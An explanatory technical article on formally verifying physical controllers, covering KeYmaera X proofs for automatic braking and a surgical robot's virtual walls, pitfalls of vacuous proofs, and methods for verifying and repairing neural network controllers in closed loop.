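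The proof assumes several things about the rest of the car, which Selvaraj and colleagues turn into requirements for other engineers. The perception software must report an obstacle while there is still room to stop, and the vehicle must carry out the acceleration the controller requests. The proof also assumes that the car never rolls backwards (v ≥ 0), so the guarantee doesn't apply on a steep, slippery hill where it might.

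They also proved a less cautious rule safe, which uses the requested acceleration instead of the maximum. If the driving program requests gentle braking at 1 m/s² in the example above, this rule needs a gap of 35.0 metres instead of 36.0. KeYmaera X confirmed that the new rule never intervenes earlier than the old one, for any permitted values of the symbols. Passengers benefit from fewer interventions because every intervention in this design is full braking.

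Some models leave out the control cycle. In one of Quesel and colleagues' teaching examples, the controller reacts the instant the car reaches the last point from which it can stop. Such models are often easier to prove safe, but a controller built on them can cause a crash. Suppose the car is 33.4 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 m/s. It can still stop, so the idealised rule permits acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 31.4 metres and the speed is 20.2 m/s. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the lorry at 5.6 m/s.

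### What the prover does, and what remains to trust

KeYmaera X proves a claim by breaking the program into smaller pieces. To prove that "α or β" is safe, it must prove both α and β safe. An assignment becomes a substitution, and a test ?Q becomes an implication, "if Q is true, then ...". For a differential equation, the prover can use the solution if there is a simple one. Otherwise it uses rates of change, as in the argument about S, which did not require solving for the car's position.

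When no program statements are left, the remaining claims are inequalities between real numbers. An algorithm can in principle decide whether any such claim is true, though in the worst case its running time grows doubly exponentially. No algorithm can prove every true safety claim about hybrid systems, as Quesel and colleagues point out, so a person often has to supply the invariant or guide the proof.

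Relying on the theorem requires trusting fairly little software. Platzer says that under 2,000 lines of KeYmaera X's code could let a false theorem through if they contained errors, and researchers have confirmed the underlying rules using two other proof systems, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. The arithmetic is a weaker point because KeYmaera X normally uses Mathematica or Z3 for it, and both are large outside programs. For some arithmetic claims, KeYmaera X can check a certificate instead, but this is practical only for claims of up to medium complexity.

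*Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (2024) attributes the small core to a technique that replaces symbols in a fixed list of axioms. It extends the technique to proofs that one program refines another, meaning that every run of the first is also a run of the second. A safety proof for a simple controller therefore also covers any detailed controller that refines it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the basic logic to two moving cars under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for how self-driving cars should keep their distance.

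A checked proof can still rest on equations that don't fit the machine, as in the wet-road crash. Platzer remarks that renaming a proved file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" doesn't make a car safer, and proposes deriving monitors from the proof. Even the bouncing-ball model doesn't fit a real ball, because it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground.

### A surgical robot with invisible walls

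The best-documented medical use of this method is on an experimental robot for operations at the base of the skull, such as removing a tumour from the nerve for hearing and balance. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) tried to prove that the robot's safety software worked and found that it did not.

The surgeon and the robot hold the instrument together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. Each boundary is a plane with a unit normal n, a perpendicular arrow of length one pointing to the safe side. If r is a point on the plane and p is the tip of the tool, the distance d = (p − r)·n is positive on the safe side and negative beyond the boundary. The specification is that a tool starting on the safe side of every plane stays there, whatever the surgeon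 does.

The robot senses the force f on the tool and converts it into a velocity:

p′ = K(p)Gf

G sets how fast the tool moves for a given push. K creates the walls. It leaves the motion unchanged when the tool is more than a distance D from a boundary, reduces it in proportion to d in the "slow zone" between D and the boundary, and is zero beyond it. In experiments this kept the tool inside the walls, but it also slowed movements parallel to a nearby wall and even movements away from it. The designers therefore switched to a law that removes only part of the velocity towards the wall:

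new p′ = p′ − (1 − d/D)(p′·n)n

Suppose the slow zone is 4 mm thick and the tool is 1 mm from the wall. The law removes three quarters of the tool's approach speed, so 8 mm/s becomes 2 mm/s, and sideways motion stays the same. If there are several walls, the software corrects the velocity for each wall in turn, starting from the previous result. The designers knew this calculation behaved oddly where walls met at acute angles, but they weren't sure whether it mattered.

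Kouskoulas and colleagues began with a two-dimensional model that has one wall and a robot that responds instantly. The tool's approach speed falls as it nears the wall and reaches zero there, so the tool never crosses the wall. They proved this in KeYmaera, an earlier version of the prover, for every pattern of force the model allows.

They then tried to extend the proof to any number of walls, but could not even write down the model. The software has to loop through a list of walls, and if the model assumes instant response, that loop would have to run inside the differential equation, infinitely many times per second. The language doesn't permit this because no computer could do it. This led the team to notice the assumption of instant response and drop it.

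### The effect of an 18.2 millisecond delay

The real robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. During that time it keeps applying its last correction, even though the tool is getting closer to the wall.

Suppose the surgeon pushes steadily towards the wall, hard enough to move the tool at speed s in open space. At a distance d inside the slow zone, the software sets the speed to sd/D. By the next decision the tool has travelled 0.0182sd/D, which is more than d whenever 0.0182s is more than D. With a slow zone 1 mm thick, any push worth more than 55 mm/s would carry the tool through the wall, from anywhere in the zone. (The thickness is only an illustration. Whether this happens in practice depends on D, the delay and the robot's top speed.)

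In the slides for their conference talk, Kouskoulas and colleagues conclude that with a realistic delay the design cannot enforce even a single boundary at high tool speeds. Letting the car accelerate at 33.4 metres is the same mistake, because in both cases the controller is correct only if it can change its command immediately.

Their redesign predicts where the tool will be during the coming cycle. If the force changes at a constant rate, the distance from the wall follows a parabola:

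d(t) = d₀ + G(f₀ − k)t + ½Gf₁t²

Here d₀ is the current distance, f₀ is the force along the normal, f₁ is the rate at which that force changes, and k is the correction the software must choose. The team divided the possible motions into seven cases. In four of them, the tool doesn't reach the wall within the cycle, so k is zero. In the other three, the software calculates a k that keeps the tool from crossing it.

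In the simplest of these cases, the surgeon pushes steadily. If the tool is 1 mm from the wall and approaching at 100 mm/s, it would travel 1.82 mm in the cycle. The software slows the approach to 55 mm/s, so the tool reaches the wall just as the cycle ends. In another case, the surgeon is starting to pull back, but the tool would still cross the wall and return before the next decision. Its position at the end of the cycle would look safe, so the software has to calculate the lowest point of the parabola.

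This version is safe for one wall. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) reports a 1,582-step proof of the two-dimensional version. A standard laptop checked the proof in 19 minutes.

### How the tool could slip through a corner

The redesigned controller was still unsafe when there were several walls. Kouskoulas and colleagues tried to prove that each correction preserved the earlier ones, but found a case in which a correction did not.

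Let wall i have normal (0, 1), so the safe side is above it, and wall j have normal (0.866, −0.5). The two walls enclose a wedge of 60 degrees. The tool is touching wall i and is close to wall j, and the surgeon's push would give it the velocity (−0.1, −1).

| Step | Velocity | Towards or away from i | Towards or away from j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended motion | (−0.1, −1) | Towards, at 1 | Away, at 0.413 |
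| After correcting for i | (−0.1, 0) | Neither | Towards, at 0.087 |
| After correcting for j | (−0.025, −0.043) | Towards, at 0.043 | Neither |

The intended motion needs no correction for wall j, but removing its downward part leaves a small leftward motion that approaches j. The software cancels this by adding 0.087 times j's normal, which points slightly downwards. As a result, the tool moves down through wall i.

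Correcting for j first doesn't solve the problem. The intended motion leads away from j, so the software doesn't change it. The correction for i then produces (−0.1, 0), which would make a tool in the corner cross j instead of i. Repeating the corrections for both walls would cut the remaining crossing speed to a quarter each time, but never to zero.

This can happen only if the dot product of the two normals is negative, which means the walls partly face each other and meet at an acute angle. If the walls are perpendicular, the dot product is zero, and correcting for one does not affect motion towards the other. A test in a box-shaped region would therefore not have revealed the problem.

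*Provable Safety in Medical Robotics*, a research summary from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that the proofs exposed two errors that testing and validation had missed. However, the designers already suspected the calculation for the corner, and the proof attempt showed what could go wrong and in which arrangements of walls.

### A controller proved for any number of walls

The final design no longer subtracts anything. It multiplies the whole velocity by a single factor k between 0 and 1:

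p′ = kGf

For each wall, the software calculates a factor that keeps the tool from crossing it, then applies the smallest factor. In the steady-push example, the tool would travel 1.82 mm towards a wall 1 mm away, so the factor for that wall is 1/1.82, or about 0.55.

A smaller factor can't make the tool cross another wall. At every moment it puts the tool on the straight line between its starting point and the point it would have reached with the larger factor. If both points are on the safe side of a plane, so is every point between them. Subtraction lacks this property because it changes the tool's direction.

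The drawback of this for surgeons is how the tool feels. In the corner example, the tool is touching wall i and pushing into it, so k is zero and the tool stops completely, even though sliding along the wall would have been safe for a moment. Kouskoulas and colleagues describe the subtractive boundary as slippery, whereas the new one brings the tool to a gradual stop without sliding.

Surgeons might want different numbers of walls, so the proof could not assume a fixed number. The team used quantified differential dynamic logic, an extension that can express statements about every wall in a list of any finite length, and a prover for it called KeYmaeraD. The theorem covers walls that are planes at any position and angle in three dimensions. The proof uses induction twice, over the control cycles and over the list of walls. One step splits into 140 cases, from ten possibilities for the force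 feedback, seven for the safety calculation, and two for which of them determines the result. The whole proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop checked it in 70 minutes.

The theorem depends on several simplifications:

- The real robot's G is nonlinear, so that surgeons can move quickly over large distances and precisely over small ones. The proof treats it as a constant.
- The model includes the position of the tool's tip, but not its angle or its shaft.
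- The electronics turn force into velocity perfectly, the software knows exactly where the tip is, and the walls don't move.
- The force changes at a constant rate within each cycle, and the software knows that rate when the cycle begins.

The last of these seems the most demanding, because a surgeon's hand could twitch halfway through the 18.2 milliseconds, which the model doesn't include. The theorem covers only the algorithm, so a programming error in the robot's software could still make the robot unsafe. It also doesn't show that the controller is useful, since a controller that locked the tool in place would satisfy the same specification.

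Later work removed some of these limits, though for wheeled robots. KeYmaera's *Case Study*, a summary by the tool's developers, describes proofs from 2017 that the robots avoid obstacles despite uncertain sensors and imprecise motors. The researchers also proved that the robots could still reach waypoints and get through intersections, which rules out the trivial solution of never moving.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

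A correct, computer-checked proof can be worthless as evidence if the model leaves out the situations in which the controller would fail. In the extreme case, the model's assumptions contradict each other, so no run can satisfy them all. The statement "after every run, the car is safe" is then vacuously true, because there are no runs.

Engineers can rule out that extreme by also proving that at least one run exists and ends safely. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two less obvious errors that pass this check. It demonstrates both by using KeYmaera X to prove a faulty braking controller safe.

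Their controller checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle during the next cycle and doesn't account for the distance needed to stop afterwards. At 20 m/s in the earlier example, it would require a gap of 2.01 metres instead of 36.0.

The model also assumes that an obstacle never appears too close for the car to brake in time. This is reasonable, because no controller could cope with one that did. But the model applies the assumption again at the start of every cycle, which hides the error.

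Suppose the car is standing 1 metre from an obstacle. It decides once per second, its top acceleration is 2 m/s², and the assumption about obstacles uses braking at 3 m/s². Full acceleration for one second would take it exactly 1 metre, so the controller permits the driving program's request for 1.8 m/s². After a second the car is moving at 1.8 m/s and is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, but braking at 3 m/s² would take 0.54 metres, so a real car would crash. In the model, an obstacle at 0.1 metres now violates the assumption, so the analysis excludes every run in which it stays there, leaving only those in which it has jumped at least 0.44 metres further away.

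The faulty controller can be proved safe with the weak invariant x ≤ m. To catch the error, Selvaraj and colleagues propose also testing whether the obstacle is free to stay where it is whenever the invariant holds. The weak invariant fails this test because it includes the car at 0.1 metres. The stronger invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x) passes, but the faulty controller can't preserve it, so the proof fails, as it should. With the missing stopping distance added to the controller, the proof and the test both succeed. The corrected controller can also be proved safe with x ≤ m, so a proof using that invariant can't distinguish the two controllers.

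The other error is to assume so much about the rest of the car that safety no longer depends on the controller. In one example, the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. Since obstacles are always at least that far away, KeYmaera X again proves the faulty controller safe.

To test for this, engineers can delete the controller from the model and look for a run that breaks the invariant. If there is none, the proof gives no evidence about the controller. The braking rule derived above passes this test because, without it, a car 34 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s could accelerate for 0.1 seconds, after which it would have 32.0 metres left and need 34.0 metres to stop.

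A model can also hide a crash by checking safety only at the end of each cycle. Selvaraj and colleagues came across this with their less cautious rule. Its first version required a gap of

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

where a is the requested acceleration. Take a car at 2 m/s with a one-second cycle and full braking of 6 m/s², whose driving program asks to brake at 4 m/s². The formula gives 0.33 metres, but braking at 4 m/s² takes 0.5 metres. From 0.4 metres away, the car would hit the lorry at about 0.9 m/s. The error arises because the car stops after half a second, while the formula has it reversing for the other half.

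The model originally required safety at every moment, which exposed the mistake. A separate formula for cars that stop within the cycle corrected it. But adding a test that each cycle lasts exactly one second makes even the wrong formula provable. The modelled car cannot reverse, so its motion ends after half a second. Because that run never completes the cycle, the test excludes it, including the crash.

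## Verifying a neural network inside the control loop

The braking proof holds for any policy because the rule takes over whenever there is too little room. If a neural network controls the brakes with no rule to correct it, the proof must show that the network never issues an unsafe command. Researchers can prove this for small networks when they know the equations of motion. Verification software bounds the network's output over a region of inputs, then uses the equations to calculate how those outputs affect the machine. Most successes so far involve networks of a few hundred neurons and systems with two to ten state variables.

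### Bounding a small network by hand

Many control networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two of them are enough for a crude cruise control. Let x be how far the car is below its target speed, in metres per second, and let the network request the acceleration

a = p − q, with p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x − 1)

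The request is zero when the car is at least 1 m/s too fast, rises steadily as the speed drops, and levels off at 2 m/s² once the car is 1 m/s too slow. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the request never exceeds 2 m/s², the top acceleration in the braking example, for any x from −3 to 3.

With two units, this is obvious from a graph. But each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 270 of them has up to 2²⁷⁰ combinations. Software therefore usually calculates bounds instead of examining each combination.

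The simplest method passes ranges forward through the network. Since x + 1 lies between −2 and 4, p lies between 0 and 4. Likewise, q lies between 0 and 2, so a lies between −2 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but loose, because it combines p = 4, which happens only at x = 3, with q = 0, which happens only when x is 1 or less.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

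αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for p and the lower line for q gives

a ≤ (2/3)(x + 3) − α(x − 1)

Choosing α = 2/3 cancels x and leaves a ≤ 2.67. (With α at 0 or 1, the bound goes back up to 4.) A bound of 2.67 is much better, but the engineer needs 2. The line above p cuts across the bend in the ReLU, and at x = −1 it is 1.33 too high.

A narrower range of inputs brings the lines closer to the true function, so the next step is to split the range at x = 0:

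| Range of x | p | q | Bound on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | At most (x + 3)/3 | Exactly 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 3 | Exactly x + 1 | At least x − 1 | 2 |

One split is enough to prove the exact limit, because in each half one of the units becomes linear and the software can treat it exactly.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this for larger networks. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with straight-line bounds, which takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes (ranges of several inputs) at once. The verifier usually looks for a counterexample first, then bounds the whole region, then splits whatever it couldn't prove. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which may mean that the network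 is unsafe or only that the bounds are still too loose.

### Why a fact about the network is not enough

The limit of 2 m/s² does not stop the car hitting a lorry, and even a more relevant property may not. Suppose a network reads the gap and the speed, and a verifier proves that it brakes fully whenever the gap is below 30 metres. If the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s stops in under 19 metres. At 20 m/s it needs 33.3 metres, so if it starts braking at 30 metres it hits the lorry at 6.3 m/s. The network satisfies the property in both cases, but whether that prevents a collision depends on the speed and the brakes.

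Researchers call this kind of check open-loop verification. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) stress in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that it can't establish safety by itself because it leaves out the physical feedback. A closed-loop problem needs much more information. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines one with eleven items, including the network, the starting states, the equations of motion, the disturbances, the time step and the unsafe states at each step.

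### Following the reachable set step by step

The most direct closed-loop method starts with a box containing every possible initial state. The software bounds the network's actions over that box, applies the equations of motion, and encloses all the resulting states in a new box, then repeats the calculation from the new box. If neither the boxes nor the motion between decisions touches an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the number of steps calculated.

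Each box includes states the machine can't reach, and the software calculates the next box from all of them, so the error grows. Consider a weight on a frictionless spring, with position and velocity scaled so that its state moves around a circle. If the software calculates eight steps per oscillation, each step turns the set of states by 45 degrees. If the set starts as a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, the upright box that contains it after the first step runs from −1.41 to 1.41, and the next box runs from −2 to 2. After one oscillation, the true set is back where it started, but the calculated box runs from −16 to 16.

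A network can make this worse if the software doesn't track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a controller halves a speed error x at each step by adding u = −x/2. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next error lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Software that treats x and u as independent gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5, and after ten steps its bound is 58, while the true error is below 0.001. Linear bounds avoid this particular mistake because they express u in terms of x.

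Better shapes and smaller boxes slow the growth but require more computation. Mitsch says in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits such guarantees in practice to a few seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight lasting hours. Teuber and colleagues tried four reachability tools on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs, using only 0.009% of the states they wanted to cover. One tool proved safety for 0.1 seconds after running for 711 seconds, and the other three reached no answer. They were comparing these tools with their own method, and the tools date from a 2022 competition, so newer versions may do better.

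A step-by-step calculation can still give a guarantee for all time. If all the states in the new boxes already lie inside the previous ones, further steps can't reach any new states, and the boxes form an invariant. This is most likely when the controller moves the machine towards a goal faster than the over-approximation grows.

### Learned Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate avoids following the motion at all. For stability, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

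V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(current state)

where κ is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its initial value within 50 steps. When the motion is too complicated for anyone to write V down, a second neural network can learn it. The verifier then combines the controller, the equations of motion and V into one large function and bounds it just as it bounded a in the cruise control.

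The verifier checks a box of states, but the machine might leave the box on its next step and reach states the verifier hasn't checked. Li and colleagues therefore choose a threshold ρ and require every state in the box to meet one of two conditions. Either V is at least ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. A machine that starts in the box with V below ρ therefore stays in the box, keeps V below ρ, and converges. The guarantee doesn't cover states in the box with V at or above ρ, so the certified region can be much smaller than the box.

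Barrier functions certify safety instead of convergence. A barrier function h is zero or positive on the safe set and satisfies

h′ ≥ −γh

there, for some positive number γ. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it never falls below zero. The braking car's margin S meets this condition under full braking, since S′ is then zero. So does the skull-base robot's original wall, with h as the distance to the wall, but only if the robot responds instantly. A learned barrier certificate in continuous time has the same weakness if the network updates its action only at intervals. (Engineers also use barrier functions to correct actions during operation, which a later section covers.)

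The usual way to learn a controller with its certificate is a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train both on sampled states until they satisfy the inequalities there.
2. Search the whole region for states where an inequality fails.
3. Add those states to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no such states are left.

A single failing state between the samples invalidates a certificate, whereas a few errors on test data are acceptable in ordinary machine learning. The loop may also never finish. Li and colleagues report that it typically needs specially designed starting values and that the resulting networks can be hard to verify.

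Training directly on the verifier's bounds can make a controller faster to verify. The software divides the region into boxes, penalises any box whose bound is on the wrong side of zero, and splits the boxes where training makes no progress. On a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also runs verification during every training iteration.

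### When a small equation error guarantees a small solution error

A physics-informed network can nearly satisfy an equation at the training points and still be wrong elsewhere. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman*, shows how to rule this out for an equation that defines a Lyapunov function:

V′ = −ω

Here ω is a positive cost that the engineer chooses, such as the squared distance from rest, and V is the total cost that builds up before the machine comes to rest. A trained network W satisfies the equation only approximately, so W′ = −ω + r. Suppose a verifier proves that |r| ≤ εω throughout the region, with ε below 1, and that the machine stays in the region and comes to rest. Adding up the errors along its path gives

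|W − V| ≤ εV

W is then also a valid Lyapunov function, because it falls at a rate of at least (1 − ε)ω.

The error has to be small relative to ω. A fixed limit on r isn't enough, because the machine takes infinitely long to come to rest. Liu constructs an example in which r always stays below an arbitrarily small limit, but the accumulated error is infinite.

The tests used an inverted pendulum with two state variables, each between −1 and 1. A certificate network with 100 units gave ε = 0.0016 and took 23 seconds to verify. With 800 units, ε fell to 0.000018 and verification took 487 seconds. The controller was a simple linear formula, so only the certificate was learned.

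Liu also applied the method to the equation for the best possible controller. Verifying a network with 400 units took about two minutes, and the bound implies that the resulting controller performs at most 0.044% worse than the best one within the certified region. Liu says higher-dimensional systems remain challenging.

### Proving that a quadrotor's paths converge

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) certified a quadrotor model with ten state variables, five times as many as the pendulum. They proved contraction, meaning that the distance between any two paths shrinks exponentially. This is useful for a drone following a planned route, because the route is one of those paths.

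A second network learns the distance measure used here, which isn't in metres. The proof requires a ten-by-ten matrix calculated from both networks to have a certain sign property at every state in the region. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries. Checking every combination of their extremes would take more than 10³⁰ tests, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 1,024.

The way the formula is written also affects the bounds. In a one-variable example, the researchers bounded the same quantity using two equivalent formulas. The standard one gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, while their rearranged version gave −5 to 0. Only the rearranged version works for the proof, which requires that the quantity is never positive.

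The controller and the distance measure each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training and certification together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Within this region, the learned distance at least halves every seven seconds.

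The theorem assumes that the paths stay inside the region, but the researchers did not prove that they do, and some paths in their simulations left it and came back. The researchers also did not limit the control inputs to what real motors can deliver. The proof therefore covers tracking under the stated conditions, but not whether the drone avoids obstacles.

### Turning a proved rule into a condition on the network

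A theorem about a control rule covers infinitely many possible controllers, but as *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) points out, it doesn't verify any particular one. Teuber and colleagues fill this gap with a method called VerSAILLE:

1. Engineers prove a control rule safe in differential dynamic logic and keep the invariant.
2. Software turns the rule into an arithmetic formula that shows which actions it permits in each state.
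3. A network verifier searches all states in the invariant for one where the network's action breaks the formula.
4. If there is none, every run of the network-controlled machine is also a run that the original theorem covers, however long it lasts.

The braking car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes achieve 6 m/s². At 20 m/s and 35.5 metres from the lorry, the less cautious rule from the previous section lets the network request an acceleration of at most about 0.49 m/s². At the same speed, the network must brake at roughly 4 m/s² or harder at 34 metres, and fully at 33.3 metres, the edge of the invariant. It therefore has to output its maximum braking exactly, which it can do if its output levels off at that value, as the small cruise control's did at 2 m/s².

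This method has no growing boxes because the proof in the first step already covers the motion. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the search for a bad action.

That search is still difficult because the formula contains terms such as v², while standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The tool N³V encloses each curve between straight segments. When the verifier finds a possible violation, N³V uses exact arithmetic to check whether it is real or comes from the approximation. For ReLU networks, the method in principle always ends with a proof or a real counterexample, though the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

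The cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs failed verification. N³V took 87 seconds to find all the unsafe regions, which made up about 3% of the inputs, and simulations starting there ended in crashes. The researchers retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the new network safe for trips of any length, except in a tiny region where the cars are almost touching, which an emergency braking system would have to cover. The model is also unrealistic because it allows accelerations of up to 100 in either direction, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds.

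A more realistic test used existing networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The researchers considered intruders in level flight and checked eight cases, one for each possible previous advisory. Two were safe, and proving this took 17 and 21 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one counterexample, a pilot who is already climbing receives an advisory to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. The proofs do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder was also climbing or descending, the researchers found counterexamples even for the two cases that were safe in level flight.

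They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. These actions led to crashes only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulation's random wind.

KeYmaera X has a small trusted core, but it does not recheck the network verifier's answer, so the link between the two tools is one weak point. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, identifies building a trusted chain of evidence from verifier to proof assistant as a central challenge.

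### Repairing an unsafe controller

When a neural network fails verification, retraining it may fix the known problem but create another elsewhere. Replacing only the last action before a crash may not help either, because by then a car could be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents a method that searches backwards for an earlier decision to change.

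The ReachECO method works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each cell. It therefore doesn't need to bound a network's output, but it still over-approximates the motion. The software calculates reachable sets until one leads to an unsafe state, then tries other actions in the cell where this happened. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. A solver combines the changes so that each cell still has only one action, and the software verifies the result again.

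ReachECO made all five cruise-control policies in the test safe for unlimited time, from starting states covering about 96% of the region from which a crash is avoidable. Given only the definition of a collision, it took about 19 seconds per controller and changed about 13% of the cells. The only alternative action in that test was full braking, because trying a wider range of actions took too long. Fine-tuning the same type of controller until it passed changed 97% of its behaviour, even though the fine-tuning software was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable.

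For each of three controllers for a docking manoeuvre, the calculation took between 15 and 65 minutes. It ran for more than 850 steps, until every reachable state had arrived at the goal. In a 2025 competition, no tool had certified all of a smaller starting region for this problem. One of the three controllers passed without changes, and the most unsafe one needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

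In a test where a car steered around two obstacles, the original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the reachable set touched an obstacle after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether those changes prevented rare crashes or only compensated for loose bounds, so some of the repaired cells may not have been dangerous.

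### How these networks compare with those in robots

| Work | System | State variables | Learned part | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | Cruise control | 2 | 256 ReLUs | 124 s | Nearly all recoverable states in the tested range, for all time |
| Teuber and colleagues | Aircraft advisories | 3 in level flight | 270 ReLUs | 17–21 min | Two of eight cases, for all time |
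| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | 64 neurons in the controller, 64 in the distance measure | 644 s with training | The whole chosen region, while paths stay inside |
| Liu | Pendulum | 2 | 100–800 units in the certificate | 23–487 s | The whole chosen region |
| Kresse and colleagues | Cruise control | 2 | Logic circuit | About 19 s with repair | About 96% of recoverable states, for all time |
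| Kresse and colleagues | Docking | 4 | Logic circuit | 15–65 min with repair | The whole starting region, until docked |

The times come from different computers and different kinds of proof, so they don't show which method is fastest.

Some real robots use networks of a similar size. Swift, a drone that beat human champions in races reported in 2023, used a policy with two layers of 128 neurons. That is the same total number of neurons as in the cruise-control network, but Swift's policy had 31 inputs instead of two. Robots that follow spoken or written instructions use far larger models. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024 for controlling robot arms, has 7 billion parameters, more than 500,000 times as many as the cruise-control network, which has about 13,000.

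Verification gets harder with the number of state variables as well as the number of neurons. Teuber and colleagues note that some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny regions around particular inputs. Covering every state is harder because the number of boxes multiplies with each variable that has to be sliced. If each variable needs ten slices, two variables give 100 boxes and ten give 10 billion. The quadrotor proof needed only 100 boxes because it sliced only roll and pitch. The bounds were tight enough without slicing the other eight variables, but that may not hold for another machine.

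## Guarantees when motion or perception is learned

The closed-loop proofs so far used equations of motion written by engineers and assumed that the controller received the machine's true state. If a network learns the motion or estimates the state from a camera, the proof also needs a limit on the network's error. Such a limit can be used to prove a safety guarantee, but it has to come from data and from assumptions about the data.

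### What a proof needs from a learned model of motion

Suppose a learned model predicts that the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the prediction is exact, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a gap of 36.0 metres before it may accelerate for another tenth of a second. If engineers can show only that the prediction is within 1 m/s² of the truth, the rule has to use 5 m/s², and the required gap grows to 42.8 metres. Better data would tighten the error bound and shorten that gap by up to 6.8 metres. If the true error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds, as in the wet-road crash.

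More generally, the true motion is x′ = f̂(x, u) + ε(x, u), where f̂ is the learned model and ε is its unknown error. The proof assumes that the size of ε never exceeds some number r. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how a barrier function h can allow for this. The controller must choose an action for which

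∇h·f̂ ≥ −γh + |∇h|r

The last term covers the worst case, in which the error points straight at the boundary. Suppose a drone is at distance h from a wall, γ = 1 per second, and the model's velocity predictions may be off by up to 0.5 m/s. At 5 metres, an exact model would let the drone approach at up to 5 m/s, while this model allows a predicted speed of at most 4.5 m/s. Closer than half a metre, the predicted motion has to lead away from the wall, so the drone can't plan to hover there.

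Engineers usually require the bound to hold in every state the machine might reach. It only has to hold along the path the machine takes, but that path depends on the controller, which creates a problem discussed below.

### Four ways to bound the error

Engineers can assume a limit on how quickly the error changes. Suppose they measure deceleration at speeds 2 m/s apart and find that the model is never off by more than 0.2 m/s². They also assume that the error changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. No speed in the range is more than 1 m/s from a measurement, so the error is at most 0.3 m/s² throughout. Sensor noise would add to this. Measurements can show that the assumed limit is too low, but they can't confirm that it is high enough, because the error could change suddenly between two measurements. Each extra variable, such as temperature or load, multiplies the number of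 measurements needed.

A Gaussian process replaces the fixed limit with probabilities. Engineers choose a kernel, a formula for how strongly the errors in any two states should correlate. The process then uses the data to calculate a best estimate μ of the error and a standard deviation σ for every state. Suppose σ is 1 m/s² before engineers take one exact measurement. At a speed where the error has a correlation of 0.99 with the error at the measured speed, σ falls to 0.14 m/s². Where the correlation is 0.5, σ is still 0.87 m/s², so the uncertainty stays large far from the data.

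The guarantee is |ε − μ| ≤ βσ, with β large enough to cover all states at once. It holds with a stated probability, provided the true error is the kind of function the kernel describes. If the kernel is too smooth for real tyres, the bound is too narrow to contain the true error. Drgoňa and colleagues report that Gaussian processes have become especially popular for estimating uncertainty in physics-informed models.

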